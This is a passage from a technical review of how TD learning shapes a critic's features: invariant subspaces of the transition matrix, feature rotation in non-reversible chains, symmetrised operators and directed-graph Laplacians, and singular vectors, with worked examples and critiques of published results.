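TD learning reduces the square of this error but treats the target as a constant. With step size α, each step therefore makes the changes

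Φ ← Φ + αΞBWᵀ and W ← W + αΦᵀΞB,

where the diagonal matrix Ξ contains the share of training steps that start in each state.

*Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Le Lan, Tu et al., 2023) simplifies this system enough to find where the features can stop changing. It gives every state its own free row of Φ, whereas in a network, changing one state's features also changes those of other states. It assumes that W reaches its best value for the current Φ before Φ changes, and it replaces noisy, discrete steps with smooth average motion. In the main results, training samples all states equally often, and G is the identity matrix, so the critic predicts the whole successor representation (SR).

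The choice of G matters most for interpretation, because an ordinary critic predicts only one value function. In that case, Tang and Munos (2023) note in *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning*, a single feature equal to V, with weight 1, has no error but contains no general information about P. Fast weights are also an imperfect model of practice. When Tang and Munos raised the learning rate of the last layers in their Atari runs, performance usually got worse.

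### Where the features can come to rest

With G = I and equal state weights, the best weights for given features are W = M⁻¹Φᵀ, where M = Φᵀ(I − γP)Φ. Inserting them into the feature update and setting the change to zero gives

Φ = (I − γP)Φ M⁻¹ΦᵀΦ.

If the d features are linearly independent, M⁻¹ΦᵀΦ is an invertible d × d matrix, so right-multiplying by it preserves the column span. The matrices (I − γP)Φ and Φ therefore have the same column span, and P maps that span into itself. So the features can be stationary only if they span a real invariant subspace of P. Reversing the argument shows that any real invariant subspace can be the span of stationary features.

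This result holds even when some eigenvalues are complex or there is no full set of eigenvectors. In the one-way corridor, the only two-dimensional invariant subspace that contains the constant is spanned by the constant and the indicator of the first state. Two features that were stationary in this subspace would carry no information about the order of the other states.

To see how features move before they rest, suppose that their columns start out orthonormal. Tang and Munos prove that ΦᵀΦ stays constant as long as the weights are at their best values, so the columns remain orthonormal. The feature update then simplifies to

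dΦ/dt = γ(I − ΦΦᵀ)PΦ(MᵀM)⁻¹,

with time measured in units that absorb the step size. The factor I − ΦΦᵀ removes the part of PΦ that the features can already build, and the remainder pulls the features towards itself. The last factor is positive definite and controls how strongly each combination of features responds.

Le Lan and colleagues assume that M is invertible for all linearly independent features. This is guaranteed if the chain is recurrent and aperiodic and training visits each state as often as the chain does, but not if training counts all states equally. For example, in a five-state corridor with γ = 0.9, the single feature (0, 0, 0, 0.77, 1) makes M very close to zero, and the best weights become enormous.

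Weighting states by how often the chain visits them causes a different problem. With G = I, the features then settle on invariant subspaces of (I − γP)⁻¹Ξ instead of those of P. In the two-room example with γ = 0.9, the leading pattern is about 4% higher in the two door squares than elsewhere, instead of constant. Both problems disappear when the stationary distribution is uniform, as on the biased ring.

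### Which resting points attract the features

A chain can have many invariant subspaces of the same dimension. Le Lan and colleagues define the top-d subspace as the one associated with the d eigenvalues with the largest real parts, provided that the next real part is strictly smaller. They prove in Theorem 1 that if P has real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors, every other d-dimensional invariant subspace is unstable.

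The reason is easiest to see when the eigenvectors are orthogonal. Suppose that the features contain the eigenvector for λⱼ but lack the one for a larger eigenvalue λᵢ. If a small amount of the missing eigenvector leaks into the feature that holds the other, it grows at the rate

γ(λᵢ − λⱼ)/(1 − γλⱼ)².

In the four-state line with γ = 0.9, two features could stay at an equilibrium spanning the constant and the pattern that separates the ends from the middle, which has eigenvalue 0. But any small component of the slower end-to-end pattern, which has eigenvalue 0.707, would grow at a rate of 0.64 per unit of time and eventually replace the ends-versus-middle pattern.

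Showing that the other subspaces are unstable does not prove that training reaches a top subspace. Le Lan and colleagues say only that the theorem "takes a step toward" showing that the features either converge to a top subspace or diverge. Their calculation implies that small disturbances of the top subspace die out, since all the differences λᵢ − λⱼ are negative there, but it leaves open whether features that start far away ever reach it. The theorem also does not cover complex eigenvalues, defective matrices, slowly adapting weights or networks that share parameters between states.

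For complex eigenvalues, the equation of motion gives a partial answer when P is normal. The growth rate becomes

γ(Re λᵢ − Re λⱼ)/|1 − γλⱼ|²,

where Re denotes the real part. If the top subspace exists, it is therefore locally stable, and every other invariant subspace without ties in real part is unstable. The biased ring falls under this rule. When P has complex eigenvalues and is not normal, the eigenvectors inside the subspace interact through MᵀM, and this simple formula no longer applies.

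### The three-state cycle

Le Lan and colleagues illustrate what happens when there is no top subspace with three states, each leading to the next and the last leading back to the first. This is the biased ring with n = 3 and p = 1. Its eigenvalues are 1 and the pair −0.5 ± 0.866i, and its transition matrix is

| | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| From 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
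| From 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The only real invariant subspaces of P are the zero subspace, the constant functions, the plane of functions whose three values sum to zero, and the space of all functions. The zero-sum plane corresponds to the complex pair of eigenvalues. P rotates this plane by 120°, so no line within it is invariant.

If the critic has two features, they should include the constant, which has the largest eigenvalue, but this leaves room for only one function from the zero-sum plane. The constant and any such function do not span an invariant subspace, because P maps the function outside that span. The zero-sum plane is invariant and two-dimensional, so it is a resting point, but it is unstable because any component along the constant grows.

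The equation of motion shows what the features do instead. Let c = (2, −1, −1)/√6 and s = (0, 1, −1)/√2, two orthonormal functions that span the zero-sum plane. Suppose that one feature is the constant and the other is u = cos(θ)c + sin(θ)s. Then

Pu = −½u − (√3/2)u′, where u′ = −sin(θ)c + cos(θ)s.

The constant and u can already build the first term, so it has no effect. The second term lies outside their span and pulls u sideways. Since M is diagonal here, with entries 1 − γ and 1 + γ/2, the angle changes at the constant rate

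dθ/dt = −(√3/2)γ/(1 + γ/2)².

With γ = 0.9, this is −0.37 radians per unit of time. After about 8.5 units, u has become −u and the two features span their original plane again. This motion repeats forever. A similar calculation shows that a plane in general position tilts towards the constant while it turns, so every starting plane except the zero-sum one ends up rotating in this way.

With one feature, the critic would converge to the constant function. With three, it could represent every function, so there would be nothing outside the features' span to change them. The problem arises only when the number of features splits a complex pair. On the eight-state ring with p = 0.9, the constant comes first, followed by three complex pairs and then the alternating pattern, so a critic splits a pair only if it has two, four or six features.

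On any such ring, a critic with two features settles on the constant and a single wave with k = 1, whose phase rotates at a speed proportional to 2p − 1. The phase rotates 40 times more slowly at p = 0.51 than at p = 0.9, so the features might appear to have converged after a short training run. In the unbiased ring (p = 0.5), the phase stays fixed once the wave has settled.

### Why Monte Carlo training does not cause rotation

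The rotation depends on how TD learning builds its targets as well as on the cycle. In Monte Carlo training, the critic learns from complete sums of rewards, so its targets do not change as the features change. Le Lan and colleagues prove that the critic's features then span the leading left singular vectors of the SR when G = I and all states have equal weight. In the three-state cycle, two features would settle on the constant function and one zero-sum function, whose phase would be arbitrary but would stop changing.

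N-step TD learning, whose target contains n actual rewards followed by the critic's discounted prediction, can also stop the rotation. Le Lan and colleagues extend their analysis to this case by replacing γP with γⁿPⁿ and adjusting G. On the three-state cycle, P³ is the identity matrix, so three-step targets let two features stop rotating. Two-step targets reverse the rotation because two steps forward around the cycle are equivalent to one step back.

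Residual gradient methods instead differentiate the target as well as the prediction. With G = I and equal state weights, the smallest achievable residual loss is the same for every set of d independent features. Minimizing this loss therefore doesn't move the features, so the method avoids rotation but learns nothing about the environment.

If P is symmetric, G is the identity and all states count equally, TD and Monte Carlo training lead to the same features. Outside this case, neither method's features are generally best for later TD predictions. Le Lan and colleagues tested a single feature in a four-state room and made the policy increasingly greedy, which increased the difference between the leading left and right singular vectors. The top invariant subspace then gave a lower TD error than the top singular vector, but neither reached the lowest possible error.

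### What rotation does to predictions

According to Lemma 5 of Le Lan and colleagues, all the planes through which the features rotate in the three-state cycle are equally good for learning a value function by TD. This is because rotating the zero-sum plane by any angle commutes with P, so rotating the features and the reward together doesn't change the size of the error. Since the lemma averages over all reward directions, rotating the features alone doesn't change the average error.

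For a single reward, accuracy does depend on the angle. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent receives a reward of 1 in state 1 only. The true values of the three states are then 3.69, 2.99 and 3.32. At one angle in each half-turn, the features can represent these values exactly, and TD learning finds them. A quarter-turn later, the best TD weights give 3.44, 3.45 and 3.12, so state 2 has the highest predicted value despite having the lowest true value.

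Someone who inspects a single checkpoint of this critic would see a constant and a smooth wave that peaks near some state. The peak's location depends only on when training stopped. Good average accuracy does not show that the wave has the right phase, because every phase has the same average accuracy. Comparing checkpoints is more informative, because if the features span different planes at different times but always share the constant, the functions from two checkpoints together span the full invariant subspace. A persistent rotation is also evidence of circulation, since the next results rule it out for reversible chains under the same idealisations.

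### Real part or modulus

Theorists disagree on which eigenvalues count as the top ones. Le Lan and colleagues rank them by real part, while Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, rank them by modulus |λ|. The two orderings give very different results on the eight-state ring with p = 0.9.

| Pattern | Real part | Modulus | Rank by real part | Rank by modulus |
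|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (k = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, tied |
| Longest waves (k = 1, 7) | 0.707 | 0.906 | 2–3 | 3–6, tied |
| Medium waves (k = 2, 6) | 0 | 0.8 | 4–5 | 7–8 |
| Short waves (k = 3, 5) | −0.707 | 0.906 | 6–7 | 3–6, tied |
| Alternating (k = 4) | −1 | 1 | 8 | 1, tied |

The growth rate above shows that the longest waves would displace the alternating pattern from the critic's features, at a rate of 0.43 for γ = 0.9, and the features would then start to rotate. An interpreter who ranked features by eigenvalue modulus would instead expect the critic to settle on the constant and the alternating pattern, which rank highest and together span a real invariant subspace.

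Each ordering is correct for a different step size. If training replaced V with r + γPV in full at each step, every pattern in the error would be multiplied by a factor of size γ|λ|. With γ = 0.9, this is 0.9 for the alternating pattern and 0.82 for the longest waves, so the alternating pattern would last longer. With a step size of α, the factor becomes |1 − α(1 − γλ)|. At α = 0.1, it is 0.81 for the alternating pattern and 0.965 for the longest waves, so the longest waves last longer. Neural networks train with small steps, so the real part is the right criterion for them.

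Ordering patterns by the real part of their eigenvalues does not always rank them by how much they matter for the value function. For γ = 0.9, the SR multiplies a pattern with eigenvalue 0.3 by 1.37 and a pair with eigenvalues 0.4 ± 0.8i by factors of magnitude 1.04, yet the pair comes first because its real part is larger. A critic could therefore use two features for a fast rotation that contributes little to most value functions. The two orderings always agree when all eigenvalues are real.

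### Tests on random matrices

Le Lan and colleagues tested their theory on 30 random 50 × 50 transition matrices P with real eigenvalues and full sets of eigenvectors. They trained three features for 100,000 steps, using the exact P, equal state weights, G = I and weights that adapted instantly. They then measured the distance between the learned and predicted subspaces, from 0 (identical) to 1 (orthogonal). TD features approached the top invariant subspace of P, and Monte Carlo features approached the singular vectors. With symmetric matrices, both methods converged to the same subspace.

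These experiments support Theorem 1 but provide no evidence about complex eigenvalues, which they excluded to avoid convergence problems. This is a strong restriction, because a large matrix without special structure rarely has only real eigenvalues. Alan Edelman proved in the 1990s that an n × n matrix of independent Gaussian entries has only real eigenvalues with probability 2^(−n(n−1)/4), or about 2^(−612) for n = 50, although transition matrices are not Gaussian.

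Another of their experiments relaxed the assumption that the critic predicts visits to every state. In a grid of four rooms, they trained five features on the values of random rewards under a policy that acted randomly 80% of the time. With enough rewards, the features trained on mutually orthogonal rewards came closest to the top invariant subspace of the SR. Those trained on independent Gaussian rewards were furthest from it at every number of rewards tested. So the features depend on which rewards the critic predicts, even when the environment and policy are fixed.

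### Why reversible chains cannot produce rotation

Tang and Munos study the joint update without assuming that the weights adapt instantly or that G is the identity. They prove that if the chain is reversible and training follows its stationary distribution, TD learning is gradient descent on a single measure of error. For one reward, this measure is ½vᵀAv, where v = Φw − V is the prediction error, A = Π(I − γP), and Π again has the stationary probabilities on its diagonal. The measure is zero only when the predictions are exact.

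The proof compares the gradient of ½vᵀAv with respect to v, which is ½(A + Aᵀ)v, with the TD update, which uses Av. The two are the same for all v only if A is symmetric, which is the detailed balance condition. For a non-reversible chain, they differ by ½(A − Aᵀ)v, where entry (i, j) of A − Aᵀ is −γ times the net probability flow from i to j. Circulation in the environment therefore adds a term to the TD update that no error function of this form can produce.

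The theorem shows that the features cannot rotate forever in a reversible chain. Gradient descent lowers the error whenever the features or weights move, so they can never return to an earlier configuration. A corollary extends the result to weights that adapt instantly. In the three-state cycle, by contrast, the features keep moving while the same error, summed over the identity rewards, stays constant.

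Without reversibility the error can rise, so Tang and Munos checked how often this matters. They generated 100 random chains of 30 states by mixing a random permutation matrix (weight 0.95) with a random matrix whose rows and columns all sum to one (weight 0.05). An agent in such a chain mostly follows the permutation's fixed loops, which number about four on average. The median error still tended to fall, though not always monotonically. It fell faster when the weights learned ten times as fast as the features, and fastest when they adapted instantly.

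These chains are far from reversible, but their uniform stationary distribution is favourable. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when an agent rarely visits some states. A falling value error also does not imply that the features converge.

Tang and Munos scored the features separately with Tr(Φᵀ(I − γP)⁻¹Φ). If P is symmetric, GGᵀ is the identity and the weights adapt instantly, this score never falls, and maximising it over orthonormal features yields the leading eigenvectors. On the non-reversible chains, the score usually rose, though again not monotonically. It rose further when the critic predicted more rewards. With two features and eight random rewards, the median score exceeded 0.8, on a scale where 1 is the maximum for the symmetrised SR.

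They interpret this as convergence to the leading eigenvectors of P, but the score cannot establish that. For any matrix S, the quantity xᵀSx depends only on the symmetric part of S, so the score is unaffected by the antisymmetric part of the SR, which encodes circulation. In the three-state cycle, the rotating features have a perfect score of 1 at every moment but never converge. A high score shows that features capture slow patterns of the symmetrised SR, but not that they span an invariant subspace of P.

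### Earlier and later analyses

Lyle and Rowland made the problem tractable by a different route. They gave the critic many outputs, each with random weights that never change, and took the limit of infinitely many outputs. They also assumed that P has real eigenvalues of distinct magnitudes and a full set of eigenvectors. If there is no reward, the features then follow

dΦ/dt = −(I − γP)Φ,

so the part of each feature along an eigenvector shrinks as e^(−(1−γλ)t). All features vanish eventually, but the patterns with the largest eigenvalues vanish last, and the subspace that the features span approaches those patterns. The critic thus picks up the environment's structure even without any reward.

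In an appendix they consider complex eigenvalues and conclude that features approach the groups of eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have the greatest modulus. Their formula, however, implies an ordering by real part. For λ = a + bi, it gives a decay rate of 1 − γa and a rotation speed of γb, so features can rotate even without the assumption of instant weights.

Learning the weights along with the features can change the outcome even in a reversible chain. Lyle and Rowland simulated a random walk through four rooms with 105 states, ten features, 20 outputs and no reward. Early in training, a typical feature resembled a smooth eigenvector. It later converged to the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue, which changes sign between neighbouring squares. They do not establish why. Under the assumptions of Le Lan and colleagues, the best weights without reward would be zero, so the features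 would not change. An interpreter who finds jagged features therefore cannot conclude that the environment is irregular.

Later theory has often kept the symmetry assumption. *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses agents that learn features by predicting their own future features. It assumes a symmetric P and, in one part, a symmetric matrix for every action, which it calls a strong and impractical assumption. It suggests that the results would extend to non-symmetric matrices whose rows and columns sum to one if the agent also learned to predict backwards in time. This would change the learning algorithm, so it would not explain what ordinary TD learning does.

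Two papers study non-reversible chains directly but address other questions. *On the Divergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning without Local Clocks* (2026) studies a variant of TD learning for average reward, and the matrix of the three-state cycle appears in its eigenvalue analysis. *Bounds on Spectral Gaps for Non-Reversible Markov Chains* (2026) applies spectral bounds to TD learning and identifies some invariant subspaces explicitly. In the chains it considers, a matrix F determines how the expected next state depends on the current one. Polynomials of degree at most d form an invariant subspace, and the eigenvalues on that subspace are products of eigenvalues of F.

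For a damped spring with random disturbances, F can have a complex pair of eigenvalues. The constant function, position and velocity together span a real invariant subspace, where three features could stop changing during TD learning. The constant function and position alone do not span an invariant subspace, because the expected next position depends on velocity.

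## What is kept and what is lost when the transition matrix is made symmetric?

Most methods for computing spectral features never meet complex or missing eigenvectors, because they first replace P with a symmetric relative. The most principled replacement averages the chain with itself run backwards. Imagine a film of the agent's long-run behaviour played in reverse. If the film shows state i, the next state on screen is j with probability

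P\*ᵢⱼ = πⱼPⱼᵢ/πᵢ.

In matrix form, P\* = Π⁻¹PᵀΠ, where Π has the stationary probabilities on its diagonal. P\* is the time reversal of P, and the symmetrised operator is

R = (P + P\*)/2.

R is itself a transition matrix. It describes an agent that tosses a fair coin at each step to decide whether to move according to P or P\*. Its stationary flow from i to j is

πᵢRᵢⱼ = (πᵢPᵢⱼ + πⱼPⱼᵢ)/2,

which stays the same when i and j swap places. R therefore satisfies detailed balance, whatever P is, and the earlier proof for reversible chains applies. R has real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors, orthogonal under the stationary weights. If P is already reversible, then P\* = P and averaging changes nothing. In the four-square room, where P lacks an eigenvector, R has the eigenvalues 1, 0.12, −0.12 and −1 and an eigenvector for each.

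### Bottlenecks in a directed graph

Chung (2005), in *Laplacians and the Cheeger Inequality for Directed Graphs*, built a spectral theory of directed graphs on this average. Her Laplacian is

I − (Π^(½)PΠ^(−½) + Π^(−½)PᵀΠ^(½))/2.

Its eigenvalues are those of I − R, written 0 = μ₁ ≤ μ₂ ≤ …, and its eigenvectors are those of R, each multiplied by Π^(½). The gap μ₂ is small when R has a non-constant pattern that decays slowly.

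To measure bottlenecks, Chung divides the states into two groups and takes the stationary flow from one to the other, divided by the stationary probability of the less visited group. The Cheeger constant h is the smallest value of this ratio over all divisions. She proves that

h²/2 ≤ μ₂ ≤ 2h,

the same bounds as for undirected graphs. In the long run, an agent leaves a group of states exactly as often as it enters, so it makes no difference to h which way the flow is measured.

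In the earlier example of two rooms with three squares each, we can replace the door with one-way doors from square 3 to square 4 and from square 6 to square 1. Each door then accounts for only one step in 18, and h = 1/9. The slowest non-constant eigenvector of R takes the values 0.81, 1 and 0.77 on squares 1 to 3 and the negatives of these on squares 4 to 6. Its sign still separates the rooms. But in the first room, its values are lower at both the entrance (square 1) and the exit (square 3) than at square 2, and an interpreter can't tell from them which is the entrance and which is the exit.

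Here P also has an eigenvector that separates the rooms, with values 1, 1, 0.46, −1, −1 and −0.46. Its magnitude is lower only at the exits, because an agent that has just come through a door is no closer to leaving than one elsewhere in the room. So symmetrising can remove information about direction even when the relevant eigenvalue of P is real.

The pattern also fades more slowly under R, by a factor of 0.79 per step instead of 0.73. This holds generally, since Chung proves that μ₂ is at most 1 − Re λ for every eigenvalue λ of P other than the eigenvalue 1 of the constant function. She also states that μ₂ is at least the smallest value of 1 − |λ| over the same eigenvalues, but this lower bound can fail. Her proof bounds the overlap between f and Pf by the largest |λ|, which is valid only under extra conditions, such as eigenvectors that are orthogonal under the stationary weights. For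 example, in a corridor of three states where every step has a 50% chance of returning the agent to the first state, P has eigenvalues 1, 0 and 0. The bound would require μ₂ ≥ 1, but μ₂ is 0.65. R can therefore have slow patterns that cannot be detected from the eigenvalues of P.

h can also be small without a narrow passage, if the policy seldom reaches some states. What looks like a wall in the eigenvectors of R may be such a region. In one of Chung's examples, two corridors of N states meet at their far ends, and at each step the agent has an even chance of advancing or returning to the start of its corridor. The stationary probability halves with each state, and h is at most 2^(−N). With N = 20, h is less than one in a million, although no state has more than two exits. In undirected graphs, h can shrink only polynomially with the number of states.

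Lau, Tung and Wang (2022), in *Cheeger Inequalities for Directed Graphs and Hypergraphs Using Reweighted Eigenvalues*, instead look for the edge weights that maximize the second eigenvalue. Their bottleneck measure is a property of the graph rather than of one agent's walk on it, so it is better suited to describing an environment than a policy.

### The ring keeps its shape but not its direction

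On the biased ring every state has the same stationary probability, so P\* is Pᵀ, the ring with p and 1 − p exchanged. The average of P and P\* is the unbiased ring for every p. Its eigenvalues are cos(2πk/n), the real parts of the eigenvalues of P. Averaging leaves the planes of waves unchanged, and the two slowest waves still place the states in the right order around a circle.

Li and Zhang show in *Random Walks on Digraphs, the Generalized Digraph Laplacian* that every non-reversible chain shares its π, R and Cheeger constant with infinitely many others, because mixing P and P\* in any proportions leaves all three unchanged. To measure what symmetrizing removes, they propose the largest singular value of the antisymmetric part of the Laplacian, which they call the "degree of asymmetry". For the eight-state ring it equals |2p − 1|, which is 0.8 at both p = 0.9 and p = 0.1, so it measures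 the strength of the drift but not its direction.

Symmetrising the matrix also changes distances. For a reversible chain, suitably scaled eigenvectors give the commute time between two states. Applied to R, the formula gives R's commute times, not the agent's. On the eight-state ring with p = 0.9, the agent takes 8.9 steps on average to reach a neighbouring state and return, and 10.0 to reach the opposite state and return, because it usually completes a lap in both cases. For R, the figures are 14 and 32. Someone who read distances from the symmetrised eigenvectors would therefore conclude that opposite states are more than twice as far apart as neighbours. Li and Zhang derive formulas for the true hitting and commute times from the Laplacian before symmetrisation.

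### The corridor depends on how the agent restarts

R does not exist for the one-way corridor. The stationary distribution puts all its weight on the last state, so computing P\* would require dividing by zero. An interpreter has to add a way back to earlier states, and the result depends on which one they choose. The table shows the slowest non-constant eigenvector of the five-state corridor for two kinds of restart, and for a random walk on an undirected graph that joins neighbouring states.

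| Construction | Eigenvalue | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, with a 10% chance of going from state 5 to state 1 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 1 | 1 | 0.48 | −0.30 |
| R, with a 10% chance per step of a jump to a random state | 0.61 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.44 | −0.16 |
| Undirected graph | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 |

Only the undirected graph puts the states in order. With resets from the end, R describes an unbiased walk around a circle, in which the agent lingers in state 5. States 1 and 4 are both next to state 5 on this circle, so they get the same value. A second eigenvector, with eigenvalue 0.31, separates them, but the two eigenvectors together arrange the states in a loop rather than a line. With random jumps, state 1 gets a value between those of states 3 and 4.

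Training environments usually restart the agent after each episode, so whoever computes R must decide whether to count the restart as a transition. Neither choice is wrong, because an agent that restarts does move in a loop. But the choice can change the apparent layout more than the agent's policy does.

### Features from directed graphs

Johns and Mahadevan (2007), in *Constructing basis functions from directed graphs for value function approximation*, tested whether Chung's Laplacian gives an agent better features than an undirected graph does. Their argument concerns value functions that change abruptly between neighbouring states, as may happen at a ledge that an agent can drop off but not climb back up. In an unweighted, undirected graph, the edge between the states above and below the ledge has the same weight as any other, and the slow eigenvectors tend to give the two states similar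 values. Chung's Laplacian weights the squared difference between two states by the flow between them, so its slow eigenvectors can change sharply across a rarely used transition.

Johns and Mahadevan report significantly better policies with the directed features in discrete and continuous tasks with irreversible actions. *Learning To Plan Using Harmonic Analysis Of Diffusion Models* (Mahadevan, Osentoski and colleagues, 2007) describes one of these tasks, a grid of two rooms in which two one-way doors lead from one room to the other. The directed features did significantly better for some goal positions, such as near one of the doors. They also seemed to help in balancing an inverted pendulum. The overview gives no figures for either task, and the grid result does not show that directed features are better in general, because the advantage depended on the goal's position.

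Johns (2010), in *Basis Construction and Utilization for Markov Decision Processes Using Graphs*, points out that the directed Laplacians are themselves symmetric matrices, because the stationary distribution makes them so. The experiments therefore compared two ways of discarding direction, not symmetric features with non-symmetric ones. One kept information about how often the agent makes each move, and that information seems to have been what helped. Johns suggests adding random jumps to guarantee a stationary distribution with no zeros, but these jumps have the side effect seen in the corridor.

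### Pulling successive states together

In a large environment, nobody can write down P or compute its eigenvectors directly. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2018), in *The Laplacian in RL*, instead train a neural network to output several numbers f₁(s), …, f_d(s) for each state. Over the observed transitions from s to s′, training minimises the average of

½ Σₖ (fₖ(s) − fₖ(s′))².

This is the graph drawing objective, which comes from methods for drawing networks with connected points close together. A penalty keeps the functions approximately orthonormal, since otherwise they could all become zero.

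For a single function f, averaging over transitions gives

½ Σᵢⱼ πᵢPᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)² = fᵀΠ(I − P)f = fᵀΠ(I − R)f.

The first equality follows from multiplying out the square, because one step leaves π unchanged. The second holds because a squared difference is the same in either direction, so a step from i to j contributes as much as a step from j to i. The slowest eigenvectors of R therefore attain the minimum under the orthonormality constraint.

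Wu and colleagues intend this result, since they define the affinity between two states as an average over both directions of travel. But someone who copies only the loss function gets the same operator without choosing it. The network's expected loss would be the same for agents on rings with p = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so no amount of data could reveal which way they turn.

The objective can also use pairs of states several steps apart, which worked better in Wu and colleagues' experiments. On the ring, using pairs two steps apart replaces the real part of λ with the real part of λ². For the longest waves on eight states, the new value is 0.5 at p = 0.5 but 0.18 at p = 0.9. The eigenvalues now depend on the strength of the drift, but still not on its direction.

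Graph drawing has one advantage over TD learning on the ring. With two features, the wave keeps rotating under TD learning, but under graph drawing it settles at an arbitrary phase because training descends a fixed loss.

### An error bound that does not assume symmetry

Giorgi and colleagues ask how well a value function can be approximated with the slowest k eigenvectors of R. They study average reward without discounting, where the value v satisfies v = r̄ + Pv and r̄ is the reward minus its long-run average. The chain can be non-reversible, as long as the agent can get from every state to every other and does not visit states in a fixed rhythm. If v̂ is the best approximation with k learned features, then

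‖v − v̂‖ ≤ ‖r̄‖ / √(μ₂μₖ₊₁) + ‖v‖ √(2ε/(μₖ₊₁ − μₖ)),

where the norms weight states by their stationary probability. The first term is the cost of using only k eigenvectors. The second is the cost of learning them imperfectly, and ε is the amount by which the graph drawing loss exceeds its minimum.

The gap μ₂ (λ₂ in Giorgi and colleagues' notation) enters because it limits how rough v can be. Normalise v to have mean zero, and let E = vᵀΠ(I − R)v be its roughness. The k eigenvectors leave a squared error of at most E/μₖ₊₁, since the part of v outside their span has roughness of at least μₖ₊₁ per unit of squared norm. Replacing R with P does not change E, and (I − P)v = r̄, so E = vᵀΠr̄ ≤ ‖v‖‖r̄‖. Also, ‖v‖² ≤ E/μ₂. Combining the last two inequalities gives E ≤ ‖r̄‖²/μ₂, and dividing by μₖ₊₁ gives the square of the first term.

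The bound does not depend on asymmetry, so it is the same for all chains that share R. It must therefore cover the worst case, the reversible chain, which has the roughest value function for a given reward. Suppose the reward on the eight-state ring follows the longest wave and the only feature is the constant. The bound then allows an error of 3.41 times the size of the reward. The error reaches this limit at p = 0.5 but is only 1.57 times the size of the reward at p = 0.9, because the agent soon passes through both good and bad states. Circulation makes the approximation easier here, so the bound is correct but loose.

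The bound weights errors by the stationary distribution, so it guarantees less about states with little weight. In the five-state corridor with a 10% chance of reset from the end, the last state has 71% of the weight. A critic could therefore have a small weighted error even if its estimates for the start of the corridor were badly wrong.

The second term becomes infinite when μₖ₊₁ = μₖ, which happens on the ring whenever k splits a pair of waves. Giorgi and colleagues show that two sets of features can then have the same loss while being as different as two subspaces can be. They repair the bound by not counting features from the tied group.

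### Formulas that are easy to misread

Wu and colleagues defined their Laplacian on a function space whose sums are weighted by the stationary distribution. Giorgi and colleagues found two later papers that give incorrect matrix versions of it. Gomez and colleagues (2024) write it as I − (P + Pᵀ)/2, which is a Laplacian only if the stationary distribution is uniform. In the original two-room example, the rows of (P + Pᵀ)/2 sum to 1.17 at the door squares and 0.92 elsewhere, so the constant vector is no longer an eigenvector, even though that chain is reversible. Touati and colleagues (2023) give I − (PΠ⁻¹ + Π⁻¹Pᵀ)/2, which is correct in the weighted space but not as an ordinary matrix.

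These slips probably did no harm. Both papers deal mainly with symmetric chains, Gomez and colleagues give the correct form in an appendix, and the graph drawing loss estimates R regardless of the formula in the text. The slips matter more to an interpreter who computes the eigenvectors from the printed formula. Giorgi and colleagues misquote the undirected Cheeger inequality, giving an upper bound of h instead of 2h. The original two rooms would violate that bound, since they have h = 0.143 and a gap of 0.205. Their theorem does not depend on it.

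### What the gridworld tests cover

Giorgi and colleagues tested the bound on 15 × 15 grids with 1 to 50 walls, using 20 features. The agent chose among four directions at random, and every move succeeded unless a wall or the edge blocked it. Adding walls lowered μ₂ and raised the error for both exact eigenvectors and those learned by graph drawing.

They then added noise by sending the agent to a random state with probability η at each step. The results show how much of the error comes from learning the features.

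| η | μ₂ | Error with exact eigenvectors | Error with learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 | 0.172 | 1.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.110 | 0.124 | 0.323 |
| 0.5 | 0.506 | 0.041 | 0.066 |
| 0.9 | 0.901 | 0.006 | 0.009 |

Without noise, the learned features have about ten times the error of the exact ones. In a poorly connected environment, imperfect training can evidently matter much more than the number of features kept.

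These experiments test connectivity well but hardly test asymmetry. Every move on the grid has an opposite that the agent picks equally often, so P is symmetric apart from any restarts at the goal. The noise experiment seems to lack even those restarts, because its reported gap at η = 0 is exactly that of a perfectly symmetric walk on an open 15 × 15 grid, (1 − cos 12°)/2 = 0.0109. Raising η adds no asymmetry, since uniform random jumps keep a symmetric matrix symmetric. The theorem covers greedy policies, momentum and one-way doors, but none of the experiments includes them.

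### When symmetrising is worth its cost

There are strong practical reasons to symmetrise. Mahadevan and colleagues note that one observed transition is enough to add an edge to an undirected graph, whereas estimating P can require many samples. R also has a complete set of real eigenvectors, so an agent that uses enough of them can represent any value function, including that of a highly non-reversible policy. R loses little that matters for finding rooms and bottlenecks, and Chung's inequality still guarantees a link between its eigenvalues and the bottlenecks.

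Symmetrising loses more when the question is about the agent rather than the map. R cannot show which way an agent circulates, and it can misstate how far apart two states are for that agent. Its slow eigenvectors also need not span an invariant subspace of P, where TD features can stop changing. A comparison with R may not reveal the problem. In the rooms with one-way doors, the room-separating eigenvectors of P and R have a weighted correlation of 0.97, so a critic's feature that followed P, and therefore marked the exits, would look like a slightly noisy copy of R's eigenvector. An interpreter might dismiss the difference as noise, although it is the only part of the feature that shows which way the doors open.

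## What do singular vectors recover?

Symmetrising gives an interpreter real, orthogonal vectors, but they belong to a different chain. The singular value decomposition provides such vectors for P itself, at the price of having two sets of them. Every real square matrix factors as P = UΣVᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and Σ is diagonal. The diagonal entries σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 are the singular values. For each k,

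Pvₖ = σₖuₖ and Pᵀuₖ = σₖvₖ.

The column vₖ of V is a right singular vector, and the column uₖ of U is its left partner. If vₖ is treated as a function of the state where the agent arrives, its average over one step is σₖuₖ, a function of the state the agent leaves. A matrix may have too few eigenvectors to form a basis, because the average of an eigenvector must be a multiple of the eigenvector itself. Every matrix has a full set of singular vectors, since the average of vₖ only has to be a multiple of uₖ.

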